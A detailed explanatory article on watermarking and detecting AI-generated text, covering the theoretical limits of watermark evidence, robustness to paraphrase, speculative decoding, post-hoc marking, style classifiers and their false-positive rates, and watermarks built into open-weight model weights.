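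In the weather example, a favoured word gives 0.65 bits of evidence and an unfavoured one gives −1.22 bits. Weighted by 79% and 21%, they average 0.25 bits, exactly the budget. A poor scoring method can lose some of this evidence, but no method can extract more. The second step of the proof fails for a green list because its output distribution, averaged over keys, is not P. A green list can therefore provide more evidence than the entropy it removes, but only by distorting the output.

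The limit implies a minimum passage length for any test. By a standard inequality in information theory, a tester needs at least 4.6 bits of evidence in total to catch 80% of marked passages at a false-positive rate of 1%. If β is 0.25 and the choices in a passage average 0.5 bits of entropy, each token gives at most 0.125 bits of evidence, so the passage needs at least 37 tokens. If the choices average 0.05 bits, as they might in a calculation, the minimum is about 370 tokens. Real tests need considerably more, because they fall short of the limit and some passages contain less evidence than others.

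### Detection in prose and mathematics

OpenAI detected about 80% of 200-token passages in psychology texts, at a false-positive target of 1%. Rijo reports that the rate was about 95% for 400-token passages. Detection rates for mathematics were "substantially lower".

Researchers at Meta give some idea of how much lower in *TextSeal2*, though they used smaller models and a stricter false-positive rate of 0.1%. Their own version of textGrain detected 38% of solutions to problems from AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, at 2,048 tokens, compared with 84% of everyday explanations at 200 tokens. Ten times the length therefore did not make up for the lack of open choices. Programs also have few open choices, which matters for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, whose EU output OpenAI also marks. In Meta's tests on short Python problems, textGrain was detectable in 46% of answers at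 256 tokens.

The right budget may also depend on the language. Li told China Science Daily that parameters tuned on English cannot simply be reused for Chinese, because vocabulary and word statistics differ, and that the entropy budget would need recalibrating. The EU, where OpenAI marks text by default, has 24 official languages, and a detection rate measured in one may not hold in the others.

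### What synonyms do to the mark

In another of OpenAI's tests, the detector caught about 92% of unedited 400-token passages. Replacing 10% of the words with synonyms lowered that to 66%, and replacing 25% lowered it to 17%, according to Luis A. (2026) in *Tus textos de ChatGPT tendrán una huella invisible que podrán delatarte*.

The detection rate falls steeply for two reasons. Each token's score depends on that token and the few before it, so one new word disrupts several scores. The detection rate also drops quickly once the average passage nears the threshold. At a 1% false-positive rate, the threshold is about 2.3 standard deviations above chance. If 92% of passages pass it, the average passage scores about 3.7. Suppose each score depends on a run of three tokens. Changing 10% of the tokens leaves 73% of the runs intact, which lowers the average to 2.7, so about 65% of passages still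 pass. Changing 25% leaves 42% of the runs intact and lowers the average to 1.6, so about 22% pass. With runs of four tokens, the pass rates would be about 55% and 12%. This calculation is rough because a synonym can be more than one token long, but the results are close to OpenAI's measured rates.

Longer texts can make up for the loss. By the same arithmetic, a text with a quarter of its words changed needs to be about seven times the original length, or some 2,900 tokens, to bring the detection rate back to 92%. The detector may still catch a lightly reworded dissertation, but not a reworded 300-word essay.

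Meta's tests are consistent with this. After random word substitutions, TextSeal2 and textGrain kept about the same number of detections. A paraphrase by another language model removed almost every watermark in the comparison. Li told China Science Daily that textGrain mainly helps against people who copy AI text and pass it on unchanged, and does little against careful rewriting.

### A further loss in predictable text

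Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, statisticians at the University of Pennsylvania, asked in October 2026 how much editing textGrain can survive in theory. They describe a text of n tokens by two numbers. One is ε, the share of positions where the link between word and key survives the edits. The other is Δ, the probability the model gives to all words other than the likeliest one, which is small in predictable text. As n grows, some test can detect textGrain when

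ε × Δ is well above 1/√n

and no test can when it is well below. For Gumbel sampling the condition is easier to meet:

ε × √Δ is well above 1/√n

In very open text, where Δ is close to 1, the two conditions are the same. But in a 10,000-token text where the most likely token has a 90% chance at every step, the mark must survive at roughly 10% of positions under textGrain and roughly 3% under Gumbel sampling. These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates because the theory ignores constant factors.

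This loss comes from the number of columns, not the entropy budget. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee ruled out the budget by constructing a simple randomised version of Gumbel sampling that removes as much entropy as textGrain but remains detectable in some cases where textGrain does not. Each of the m columns holds only 1/m of the probability, so the key can make a word at most m times as likely. With two columns, a word with a 1% chance can rise to at most 2%, and its appearance gives at most 1 bit of evidence. Gumbel sampling can raise the same word to 100%, in which case its appearance gives 6.6 bits. In predictable text, these rare words provide much of the evidence that survives editing.

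The practical loss is probably smaller than the theory suggests. Meta's version of textGrain has 256 columns, so the cap prevents certainty only for blocks with a probability below about 0.4%. The advantage of Gumbel sampling also depends on a more sophisticated test than the usual one, which adds up the scores and gives both schemes the same theoretical limit. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee propose a test that instead scans for unusual numbers of high scores. It uses the same scores as OpenAI's published detector and does not require the model's probabilities or the budget. If a provider increased the number of columns with the length of the text, this test could recover some or all of the loss, while the plain sum could not.

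### Output quality

OpenAI compared marked and unmarked output from its frontier model Astra on several benchmarks and found no practically meaningful loss, according to 樊. Luis A. adds that Astra ran at its maximum reasoning setting and that OpenAI saw no significant overall difference.

The mathematics predicts this for single answers, and checks by Meta, a competitor, support it. Meta's researchers found no sign that their version of textGrain distorted the model's probabilities, and they report that accuracy on the AIME problems did not change.

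The benchmarks are weaker evidence about prose. When a question has one right answer, the watermark has few word choices to influence, and a model with plenty of time to reason can correct a mistake before it answers. Human judgements would be better evidence about writing. Meta's 6,000 human comparisons for TextSeal, its earlier watermark, found no perceptible difference. TextSeal is also distortion-free, so the result probably applies to textGrain, but the study didn't include text from ChatGPT.

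The budget roughly measures the loss when someone repeats a request, which neither kind of test does. If a user wants a particular one of two equally likely endings and retries once, the chance of getting it is 75% without a watermark and at most 55% with SynthID-Text under one key. With textGrain, it is 67% at a β of 0.25 and 60% at a β of 0.5. The reports on OpenAI's launch do not give the value of β it chose for ChatGPT.

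### Drafts from a smaller model

All these calculations assume that one model writes one token at a time. Large services often use speculative decoding instead, which Google also tested with its watermark. A small model drafts several tokens and a large model checks them, which saves time because checking them takes about as long as writing one. The software keeps the tokens before the first rejected one, replaces that one, and starts a new round.

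The rule for rejecting tokens preserves the large model's probabilities. Suppose the large model gives "grey" and "overcast" 50% each, while the small one gives them 70% and 30%. The software always keeps "overcast", since the small model proposes it too rarely, and keeps "grey" with a probability of 50/70, or about 71%. The text therefore has "grey" in 50% of cases (70% × 50/70). In the 20% of cases where the software rejects "grey", it writes "overcast" instead, which raises "overcast" from 30% to 50%.

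A watermark complicates the replacement. If the small model uses the key when it drafts, it tends to propose words the key favours. When the software rejects "grey", the replacement is a word that ranked below it under that key. In Meta's tests, these replacements scored 0.84 on average under the draft key, compared with 1 for unmarked text, so they weakened the evidence from the rest of the passage. The last token of each round made up 37% of the text.

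Using the same keyed numbers to draw the replacement would distort the output, because whether the draft succeeded already gives some information about them. A provider can use a second key for the replacements, which keeps the speed. But the tester doesn't know which tokens the software replaced, so they have to combine the scores from both keys, which weakens the evidence.

The other approach, which OpenAI's report recommends for textGrain, is to apply the watermark to both models' probabilities before comparing them. The replacement then carries the mark. But the software rejects more drafts, because the two marked distributions can be further apart than the originals under a given key, and on average they are never closer. In Meta's tests, tokens per round fell by 5%, from 2.74 to about 2.6, so a 200-token answer would need about 77 passes through the large model instead of 73.

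TextSeal2 avoids this choice by continuing the race from Gumbel sampling, in which the key sets how far each token has to run. The distances follow an exponential distribution, which has no memory, so when the drafted token finishes, the distances left for the other tokens are as random as newly drawn ones. If the software has to replace the drafted token, it lets the others continue at speeds that match the large model's requirements. The remaining distances still depend on the key, so the replacement carries the watermark too. Replacement tokens scored 1.34 on average, close to the 1.42 for drafted tokens that the software kept.

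### Meta's comparison

The Meta team compared the designs on answers that Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model, gave to everyday questions. In the runs with drafting, a model with 0.8 billion parameters proposed eight tokens at a time. The table gives the percentage of 200-token answers detected at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, with all designs at the same level of diversity.

| Watermark | Without drafting | With drafting | Effect on tokens per round |
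|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text | 89 | 50 | none |
| TextSeal | 81 | 71 | none |
| AutoMark | 91 | 60 | none |
| textGrain, second key for replacements | 89 | 67 | none |
| textGrain, OpenAI's own method | – | 84 | 5% fewer |
| TextSeal2 | 91 | 89 | none |

TextSeal2 takes its method of mixing fresh noise into the keyed numbers from AutoMark. Without drafting, the two are statistically the same and scored the same. TextSeal needs twice as much text to reach the same certainty because averaging the scores from its two keys halves the signal but reduces the noise only by a factor of √2.

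Without drafting, textGrain and TextSeal2 are about equal. At 100 tokens, TextSeal2's detection rate was 11 points higher on Llama-3.1-8B, about the same on Qwen3.5-9B, and 5 points lower on the larger Qwen3.5-27B. textGrain is slightly ahead on a different measure of diversity. The team estimates that solving a transport problem for every token can improve the signal-to-noise ratio by only a few per cent over its own fixed setting.

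Meta's headline claim is that, with drafting, TextSeal2 leads textGrain by 22 points, but this compares it with a version of textGrain that uses a second key for the replacements. Against the method in OpenAI's report, the lead is 5 points, with a 95% interval from −1 to 11, so it may be due to chance. The lead was clearer with four drafted tokens per round and almost disappeared with sixteen. TextSeal2 seems to detect about as much as OpenAI's method while avoiding the 5% loss of accepted tokens.

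Meta has an obvious interest in this result. OpenAI's code was not public, so the Meta team tested its own reconstruction, and it acknowledges that the settings in ChatGPT may differ. OpenAI has a similar interest in its own claim that textGrain "matched or exceeded" the other methods it tested, including SynthID, and Rijo found no figures to support that claim.

Without drafting, a detector that gives high-entropy tokens more weight, as EWD does, narrows the gap further, raising detection at 200 tokens to 97% for both textGrain and TextSeal2. With drafting, it raises detection to 95% for TextSeal2 and 76% for the second-key version of textGrain.

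### Time per token

textGrain also takes longer to pick each token. To solve the transport problem, the software rescales the rows of the table, then the columns, and repeats this until both add up correctly. It can prepare the keyed values while the model is still computing. But it cannot begin rescaling until it has the model's probabilities, and the model cannot begin the next token until the software has finished.

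In Meta's implementation this took 1 to 3 milliseconds per token, or 0.2 to 0.4 in a stripped-down version. Gemma 7B needed about 15.5 milliseconds per token in Google's tests, so this step would add about 6% to 19% in the full version and 1% to 3% in the stripped-down one. Meta and Google used different hardware, though, and OpenAI has a strong incentive to write a faster version. TextSeal2 doesn't need this step, and when the keyed work was done in advance, it stayed within 0.9% of the time for ordinary sampling. For drafting, the Meta team counted tokens per round but did not measure the speed of a service.

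A slowdown of a few per cent matters to a company that serves hundreds of millions of people, and it gives the company's engineers a reason to prefer a weaker watermark. They can recover the speed, with no difference visible to users, by drawing replacements under a second key, but in Meta's tests this cut textGrain's detection rate from 84% to 67%. A detection rate measured on the sampler alone can therefore be too optimistic for text from a live service, and the live rate may change when the provider changes its drafting method, even if the watermark stays the same.

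A provider that controls the logits and the sampler can therefore add a mark, but to keep it strong in a fast service, the provider also has to control the small model's sampler, the rule for accepting drafts and the record of which contexts it has already used. A cloud company that runs OpenAI's models on its own serving software would have to build in all of these. OpenAI said it was working with its cloud partners to offer the watermark through their services.

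### Who gets marked text

OpenAI marks much less of its output than Anthropic does. *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the watermark is on by default for eligible users of both products on every plan in the EU. Rijo notes that OpenAI did not say what makes a user's output eligible. Elsewhere, ChatGPT's text remains unmarked by default. The watermark is also off by default in the API, though customers anywhere in the world can switch it on for some models. An app built on OpenAI's models may therefore return unmarked text even to a reader in the EU.

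Someone who wants unmarked text can use an OpenAI model through the API without turning on the watermark, which is much easier than replacing a quarter of the words. Claude's users have no such option. OpenAI says the regional launch gives it "room to learn from real-world use and feedback", and its announcement calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations.

Only approved researchers and expert organisations can use the detector, and OpenAI decides on each application separately. Abu-Fadel thinks some newsrooms might qualify. The detector reports whether it finds OpenAI's mark, without identifying the user or revealing the prompt. OpenAI says it keeps the detector off the public web partly because the results could be wrong. Li adds that with unlimited access, people could keep rewording a text until the detector no longer found the mark.

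OpenAI plans to release textGrain as open source. Researchers could then check Meta's comparison against the real code, but they would also need the key to detect ChatGPT's text. As of mid-November, OpenAI's provenance page listed no changes to its text watermarking since the October launch.

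## Marking or detecting text without the provider's help

Most schools, publishers and resellers of AI services see only finished text, and few can use the providers' detectors. They can add their own marks only to text they distribute, such as a reseller's chatbot answers or a publisher's articles. A school can't mark an essay that ChatGPT wrote for a student at home, so it has to look for unintentional signs of machine writing.

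### What commercial interfaces expose

Some commercial APIs let customers adjust the logits of chosen tokens, see the probabilities of the few most likely tokens, or request several answers at once. The adjustments usually apply to the whole reply, whereas a green list changes with every token and covers up to half of a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 tokens. A customer could instead favour the same few hundred words throughout. But Chang, Krishna and colleagues (2024) point out in *PostMark* that a fixed list is easy to uncover, because anyone who can use the detector can submit "apple apple apple" and learn whether "apple" is on it.

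Access to the top probabilities is more useful. A customer could request one token at a time and use a key to draw each one from those probabilities, as in Gumbel sampling. A 200-token answer would then take 200 requests, each containing the prompt and the text so far. With a 500-token prompt, the model would process about 120,000 input tokens instead of 500. The method also works only if the interface can continue a half-finished reply.

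Providers have reasons to withhold a model's logits and token probabilities. *A Watermark for Black-Box Language Models* (Bahri and Wieting, 2024) cites research showing that outsiders could steal parts of a commercial model through an API that exposed its logits. Providers also worry that competitors could use the probabilities to train copies. But any customer can get several samples, by repeating a request if necessary, and Bahri and Wieting built a watermark that needs nothing else from the provider.

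### Choosing among several samples

A reseller using this method builds each answer in blocks:

1. It requests m continuations of at most k tokens each.
2. It hashes every run of four tokens with its own key, which gives a number between 0 and 1 for each run. A run that appears in several continuations counts for only one of them.
3. It adds up the numbers for each continuation and converts the sum into a score u, the probability that the same quantity of random numbers would have a lower sum.
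4. It keeps the continuation with the largest u^(m/c), where c is how often that continuation came up, and starts the next block from there.

If k is 1 and m is very large, c/m approaches p, the model's probability for a token, and step 4 becomes Aaronson's rule, R^(1/p). The method is also distortion-free. If all m continuations are different, each is equally likely to win when averaged over keys, so the reseller gets an ordinary random sample from the model. The proof assumes that the hashed runs are independent, which is only roughly true of real text.

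The mark is stronger when the reseller chooses among more candidates and makes more choices. On average, the best of four random scores is 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 16 is 1.77 above, and the best of 32 is 2.07 above. Choosing separately for each of B blocks multiplies the average by √B. Choosing once among 16 complete answers therefore gives 1.77 standard deviations, less than the 2.3 needed for a 1% false-positive rate, while choosing among 16 continuations for each of four blocks gives 3.5.

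The reseller pays for every continuation it discards. The table estimates the cost of a 200-token answer to a 500-token prompt, assuming that output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens and that the provider charges for the prompt once per block. The last column shows how well Bahri and Wieting's detector separated marked from unmarked Mistral-7B text in passages of 25 to 250 tokens (0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect).

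| Tokens per block | Continuations | Expected standard deviations above chance | Cost, as a multiple of one ordinary answer | Measured separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 0.83 |
| 50 | 16 | 3.5 | 12.2 | 0.93 |
| 50 | 32 | 4.1 | 22.9 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 4 | 4.6 | 10.6 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 16 | 7.9 | 18.6 | 0.98 |

Generating four continuations for every 10 tokens works as well as generating 32 for every 50, at less than half the price. But with the shorter blocks, the reseller has to make 20 rounds of requests one after another, so the user waits longer. Shorter blocks also seem to lower quality. An AI judge compared each answer with the model's most predictable one. It preferred ordinary random samples 50% of the time, samples marked in blocks of 50 tokens about 48% of the time, and samples marked in blocks of 10 tokens 43–46% of the time.

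Bahri and Wieting suggest a cheaper version, in which the reseller buys one answer and has a small model paraphrase it m times. The paraphrases share many word sequences, which weakens the mark. In either version, the reseller can add its mark to text that already carries the provider's, and each company can test for its own mark with its own key. The provider's watermark may still interfere, because repeated answers under one key tend to be more alike and give the reseller less to choose from. After Gemini 1.5 Pro paraphrased the marked text, the detector did little better than guessing at every block length.

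### Inserting keyed words

Older methods for marking finished text swapped words for synonyms. *A Survey on Detection of LLMs-Generated Content* (2023) describes one that secretly assigns every word a value of 0 or 1, then replaces many of the words valued 0 with synonyms valued 1. In tests, Chang and colleagues could detect this mark in 99% of GPT-4's texts, but in only about 1% after another model had paraphrased them.

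The PostMark method ties the mark to the subject of the text. It uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. Texts on similar subjects have similar embeddings.

1. The marker makes a table of 3,266 common words and randomly assigns each one the embedding of some unrelated passage. This table is the key.
2. The marker computes the embedding of the text, looks up the words with the closest entries in the table, and keeps those whose real meaning fits best. The number of words is 12% of the text's word count.
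3. GPT-4o rewrites the text to include them all.
4. To test a text, the marker computes its embedding, recreates the word list and counts how many of the words, or close synonyms, appear.

Paraphrasing changes the meaning of a text very little, so the tester still gets roughly the same list. At a 1% false-positive rate, PostMark caught 99.4% of marked GPT-4 texts, and 59–65% after GPT-3.5 had paraphrased them sentence by sentence. For Mistral-7B, a green list's detection rate was about the same before paraphrasing and fell to 16–24% afterward.

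This robustness comes with a loss of text quality. GPT-4's answers grew from 301 tokens to 507 on average, and some of the additions were padding or invention. In one example, a sentence about a dry mountain that sustains life gained a metaphor about an "armor of resilience". In another, the rewrite added praise for an air force officer's attention to detail, which the original had not mentioned. In biographies by Llama-3-8B, the share of claims that Wikipedia supported fell from 40.2% to 37.3%, about as much as with a green list.

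Two human readers nevertheless judged the marked version at least as good in most of 20 pairs, and they found only 3% of the inserted words when asked to look for them. With 20 pairs, a moderate loss of quality could easily go unnoticed. At 2024 prices, marking a 300-token text cost about 3.7 cents. (The paper's figure of $1.20 per 100 tokens should be 1.2 cents.)

### Rewriting with a marked model

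Someone who can run an open-weight model can have it rewrite a finished text and apply a standard watermark as it writes. The watermark is added through this second model's sampler, so no access to the original provider's sampler is needed. Fernandez, Sander and colleagues at Meta tested this in *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025), using models from four families with 135 million to 70 billion parameters. Their software splits a text into chunks, tells the model to rephrase each one without changing its meaning or style, and combines the watermark evidence from all the chunks.

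The team compared five main watermark designs on 100 passages of about 200 tokens from Dickens's novels. With ordinary sampling, Gumbel sampling gave the best balance between detectability and preserving meaning. It always gives the same answer to the same request, which is its main drawback in a chatbot but hardly matters when a publisher needs only one version. Larger models preserved meaning better but concentrated probability on fewer words, so only the smaller models could carry a strong mark.

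Raising the temperature made the mark much easier to detect. When Llama-3.1-8B rewrote English Wikipedia text at a temperature of 0.8, the median rewrite had a score that unmarked text would reach about 1.5% of the time, so a test with a 1% false-positive rate would miss more than half of the rewrites. Unmarked text would reach the median score about once in 6,500 times at a temperature of 1.0, and about once in 140 million at 1.2. An automated measure of similarity to the original fell only from 0.96 to 0.95. For Russian it fell from 0.91 to 0.84, though the measure may be less accurate outside English.

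Rewriting can damage a text even when these similarity scores are high. In a rewritten scene from *A Christmas Carol*, the mark was strong and the similarity score was 0.90. But Scrooge's joke that the ghost has "more of gravy than of grave" about it became a remark about gristle and flesh, losing the pun, and the crumb of cheese disappeared from the list of things that might have upset his stomach. A publisher of fiction could hardly accept such changes, though they may do less harm in a product description.

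The results were worse for code. The team started with correct Python solutions, so any program that failed after rewriting had been broken by it. At a temperature of 1.0, 92% of Llama-3.1-8B's rewrites still worked, but at a false-positive rate of 0.1% the detector caught only 3% of the working ones. At 1.4 it caught 29%, but only 71% of the rewrites worked. The 70-billion-parameter model kept at least 90% of the programs working at every temperature, but the detector caught almost none of them. Most of the programs were short, which made detection harder.

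When Llama-3.2-3B rewrote 4,000 tokens of Dickens in one go, it shortened the text to 70% of its length. Rewriting the text in 500-token chunks kept 86% of the length and left a much stronger watermark.

A positive test after any such rewrite shows that the text went through the marking software, but not who composed it, since a publisher can mark a novelist's work in the same way. The mark can help the publisher trace copies. It can't help a teacher determine whether a machine wrote an essay that never went through the software.

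### Detecting text that nobody marked

Style classifiers are the main option for text that someone else produced. A developer such as Pangram or GPTZero trains a model on many human and AI texts to tell them apart, then sells access to it. Pangram also offers a smaller open version, based on a 3-billion-parameter language model, which labels English text as human, AI-edited or AI-generated. Binoculars, a free alternative, needs no labelled examples. It divides the text's perplexity under one language model by a measure of how far that model's predictions differ from those of a related model. A low ratio suggests machine writing.

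The best commercial classifiers now rarely flag human writing as machine-written. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Pangram 4 flagged two of 20,100 web pages from before 2022, when machine-written pages were rare. It caught 70.8% of machine-written texts in languages other than English. On RAID, a benchmark of mostly 2023-era English output, the published overlap with the open version implies that Pangram 4 caught about 87%.

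The open version shows that a claimed error rate can be far too low for new material. The researchers set its threshold to flag 1% of human texts in a benchmark. On web pages from before 2022, it flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages and 28.5% of the bilingual ones. The errors clustered on particular sites, which suggests that page templates caused them.

In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) ran GPTZero and Pangram on essays from three years of applications to a US master's programme, all written before ChatGPT was widely available. Each applicant submitted about five essays of 250 to 500 words. The table gives the range over the three years.

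| Classifier and label | Essays wrongly flagged | Applicants wrongly flagged at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram, "AI" | 0.0–0.1% | 0.2–0.5% |
| GPTZero, "AI" with high confidence | 0.1–0.3% | 0.5–1.4% |
| GPTZero, "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 1.0–1.6% | 4.7–6.8% |
| Pangram, "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4–2.8% | 6.3–11.9% |

A university that acts only on Pangram's "AI" label would wrongly suspect two to five of every 1,000 honest applicants. If it also acts on the "mixed" label, it would wrongly suspect 63 to 119. GPTZero gave the researchers free access, a possible conflict of interest, but Pangram's results support the same conclusion. The researchers could not measure how many AI essays the classifiers missed, but they cite a 2025 audit by Jabarian and Imas that found low miss rates for text written entirely by AI.

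So far, classifiers have not become worse at detecting unaltered model output as models have improved, though Aaronson expected them to. In tests by Visokay and colleagues, even the open version of Pangram flagged 94% of essays and scientific texts that people co-wrote with current models.

A student who uses a tool to reword machine-written text so that it sounds human is unlikely to be caught by a classifier. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram missed 19% of AI-processed versions of older academic abstracts, and 98.5% after the researchers altered them to sound human.

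### Non-native writers

The belief that classifiers discriminate against non-native speakers goes back to a 2023 study of seven early detectors. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) recounts that one of them flagged nearly 98% of English-test essays by Chinese students as machine-written. Turnitin, which sells a detector to schools, later reported a significant difference between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words.

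Some freely available detectors still fail badly. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native writers had produced before ChatGPT. False-positive rates ranged from 0% for Binoculars to 100% for a method that only checks how predictable each word is. Professional editing by humans raised the rate for some detectors and lowered it for others. Fast-DetectGPT's rose from 25% to 32%, while MAGE's fell from 17% to 8%. One of the researchers works for the editing company that supplied the texts, and the study did not include Pangram or GPTZero.

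Isley and colleagues did test those two, and found no sign of more false positives among international applicants or those who had taken an English-language test. Applicants to a competitive American programme probably write better English than most learners, so the result may not hold for beginners. There is even less evidence about other groups. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) describes anecdotal reports that both people and detectors mistake autistic writing for AI, but cites no earlier perplexity measurements to support them.

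For the commercial detectors, AI help with language may now be a bigger problem than an author's writing style. In the study of academic abstracts, Pangram flagged none of the originals from 2013–15, but it flagged 64% of them after an AI model had lightly edited them. GPTZero flagged 38% of the edited versions. A researcher who wrote every argument and used a chatbot to polish the English could therefore be accused of submitting machine-written text. A check for Claude's watermark would probably miss a light grammar correction.

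### Classifiers compared with watermarks

A classifier covers far more text than a watermark detector. It can flag output from companies that don't use watermarks, from open-weight models, from ChatGPT outside the EU, and from the years before any company began watermarking. This allows estimates that no set of watermark detectors could produce. Visokay and colleagues used two classifiers, corrected for their error rates, to estimate that 24% of crawlable web pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026.

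Watermarks aren't clearly more accurate than classifiers either, at least on short texts. At OpenAI's false-positive target of 1%, about 5% of honest applicants who each submit five essays would have at least one flagged, roughly ten times the highest rate for Pangram's "AI" label. A stricter threshold would miss more marked text. The classifiers and the watermark have not been tested on the same texts, so this comparison is approximate.

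Watermarks have the advantage that a tester can explain their errors. If the detector works as designed, a false positive means that someone's words matched a secret key by chance, whatever their writing style. False-positive rates still need checking, because common phrases can happen to match a particular key. Fernandez and colleagues tried 50 keys for each setup, kept the one that gave results closest to chance on unmarked text, and confirmed the false-positive rates on 1.5 million Wikipedia documents.

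A classifier gives a label and perhaps a score, but no evidence that an accused student could examine, such as the source of a plagiarised passage. A low average error rate also doesn't show that the risk is low for a particular writer, whose normal style may resemble a model's. The admissions data are somewhat reassuring here. If errors were independent across essays, a rate of 1.4% per essay would affect 6.8% of applicants with five essays. Pangram's actual figure in 2020 was 6.3%, so the errors were not heavily concentrated on a few people.

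In practice, an accused student can't inspect a watermark result either, since the provider keeps the key and may release only a verdict. The school also depends on the provider to grant access to the detector and keep it running, and it would have the same problem with a search of the provider's logs. A school that uses a classifier depends on a different company, which can change its prices or its model, but the school can buy a second opinion from a competitor or run an open classifier itself.

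A watermark that anyone could test for with a public key would remove much of this dependence on the provider, but Aaronson did not know how to build one. In *DHMARK*, Fu, Qian and colleagues (2026) propose a version in which the provider signs a short public record and the text carries many small pieces of evidence for it. In a trial with 30 prompts per setup, their test accepted every unedited marked text and at least 96.7% after various edits, and it rejected all unmarked texts. They acknowledge that a forger may be able to imitate the mark if anyone can compute which words it favours. The provider would also still have to build the mark into its sampler.

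## Open-weight models: marks built into the weights

The watermarks in Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT all depend on the sampler, which a developer no longer controls once it publishes a model's weights. The weights themselves contain no watermark, so anyone who downloads them can generate unmarked text with an ordinary sampler.

vLLM, a free program that many companies use to run open-weight models, is a good example. In September 2026 it gained a watermark based on Gumbel sampling, which Rialland, Veitner and Ruiz (2026), in *Watermarking in vLLM*, describe. A company that serves an open-weight model can use it to mark its replies and test for them later. Quality seems to suffer little, since Qwen3.5-27B's scores with and without the mark differed by only one or two points on three benchmarks, within the margin of error. But the mark needs a secret key from whoever runs the program, and someone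 who uses the same model to write fake reviews has no reason to supply one.

### How much text comes from open-weight models

Open-weight models produce a large share of AI output, though estimates vary. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, reported in July 2026 that open models account for about a third of AI usage. In June, Tunguz, an investor and blogger, put them at 69% of the tokens from identifiable models on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models.

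Neither figure measures how much published prose these models write. Business Standard (2026) reports that open models handle a disproportionate share of coding-assistant and autonomous-agent work, which uses many tokens, while closed models still dominate everyday chatbot use. The share of student essays or news articles that come from open models may therefore be well below a third. Much of the open-model traffic also goes through hosting companies, which control the sampler and could mark the text.

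People who switch to an open model to avoid a watermark give up little, because a model several months behind the best closed ones can still write a good essay. Epoch AI, a research organisation, calculated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap is somewhat wider in some fields. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a British government estimate of four to seven months.

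### Training a model to imitate a watermark

A developer can instead change the weights so that ordinary sampling produces a detectable pattern. In 2024 Chenchen Gu and colleagues showed that a model could learn this from a watermarked one. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, describe the method, which works like this with a green list:

1. The developer makes two copies of a model, a teacher and a student.
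2. Both copies read the same text and calculate probabilities for each next token. The software adds the green-list bonus to the teacher's logits but leaves the student's alone.
3. Training adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. It minimises the sum, over all tokens, of the KL divergence between the two distributions.
4. The developer publishes the student.

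In the weather example, a bonus of δ = 2 gives the green "grey" a probability of 88% in the teacher and the red "overcast" 12%. The student starts at 50/50 and moves towards 88/12. Once it gets there, text sampled from it in the usual way contains more green tokens than normal, and the developer can count them with the ordinary green-list test.

In a simpler version, the teacher generates marked text and the student trains on it like any other text. This requires only the teacher's text, not its probabilities.

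The student has to learn which tokens are green in each context. A model with Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has 32,000 lists to learn if the lists depend on one preceding token, and about a billion if they depend on two. Gloaguen and colleagues therefore tested lists that depend on one token, although these are the easiest for an outsider to reconstruct.

### GaussMark's random change to the weights

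*GaussMark* (2025) describes a watermark that needs no training. The developer selects some of the weights, draws a random number for each from a normal distribution with mean 0 and a small standard deviation σ, and adds it to the weight. These random numbers are the key. In their tests, Gloaguen and colleagues added them to one matrix of Llama-2-7B, which contains about 45 million of the model's 7 billion weights.

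To test a passage, the developer runs it through the original model and calculates a gradient, g. For every altered weight, g gives the rate at which the log-probability of the passage would rise if that weight increased. With ξ for the key, the test statistic is

ψ = (ξ · g) / (σ‖g‖)

The numerator multiplies each change in the key by the matching entry in the gradient and adds up the results, which gives approximately how much the key raised the log-probability of the passage. The denominator is the standard deviation that this sum would have by chance.

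Suppose the key changed only three weights, by 0.012, −0.008 and 0.005, with σ at 0.01, and the gradient for a passage is 3, −1 and 2. The numerator is 0.036 + 0.008 + 0.010 = 0.054. The gradient's length is √14, or about 3.74, so the denominator is 0.01 × 3.74 = 0.0374 and ψ is 1.44. Unmarked text would score at least that high about 7% of the time, so the passage would not reach the threshold of 2.33 for a 1% false-positive rate.

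For text written without the key, ψ follows a standard normal distribution exactly, whatever the style or subject. But this guarantee averages over all the keys the developer might have drawn, and a published model has only one. Texts with similar gradients get similar scores under that key, so one kind of human writing could produce more false alarms than another.

A larger σ makes the mark easier to detect but distorts the output more. For small changes, doubling σ roughly doubles the average score of marked text and quadruples the KL divergence from the original model. The GaussMark paper says the method's effect on text quality needs more investigation before anyone can deploy it safely.

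GaussMark avoids one drawback of Gumbel sampling and SynthID-Text. Its sampler still uses fresh random numbers, so a user who repeats a request can get a different answer, though the model's slight preferences stay the same.

### MarkTune's fine-tuning

Zhao, Wu and Block (2025), in *MarkTune*, start with a weak GaussMark key and train the model to make it easier to detect. (Block also helped design GaussMark.) The training repeats three steps:

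1. The model writes several continuations of each prompt.
2. The software scores every continuation with GaussMark's test, using the key and the original model.
3. It adjusts the weights to make high-scoring continuations more likely, with a penalty if the quality of the model's writing falls.

The training maximises

average ψ − λ × quality penalty

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. Reinforcement learning for language models usually penalises any move away from the original model. That would work against the watermark, because a stronger mark requires such a move. MarkTune instead measures how well the model still predicts human-written text, or how close it stays to a stronger model from the same family. When the researchers tried the usual penalty, the result was no better than GaussMark at the same quality.

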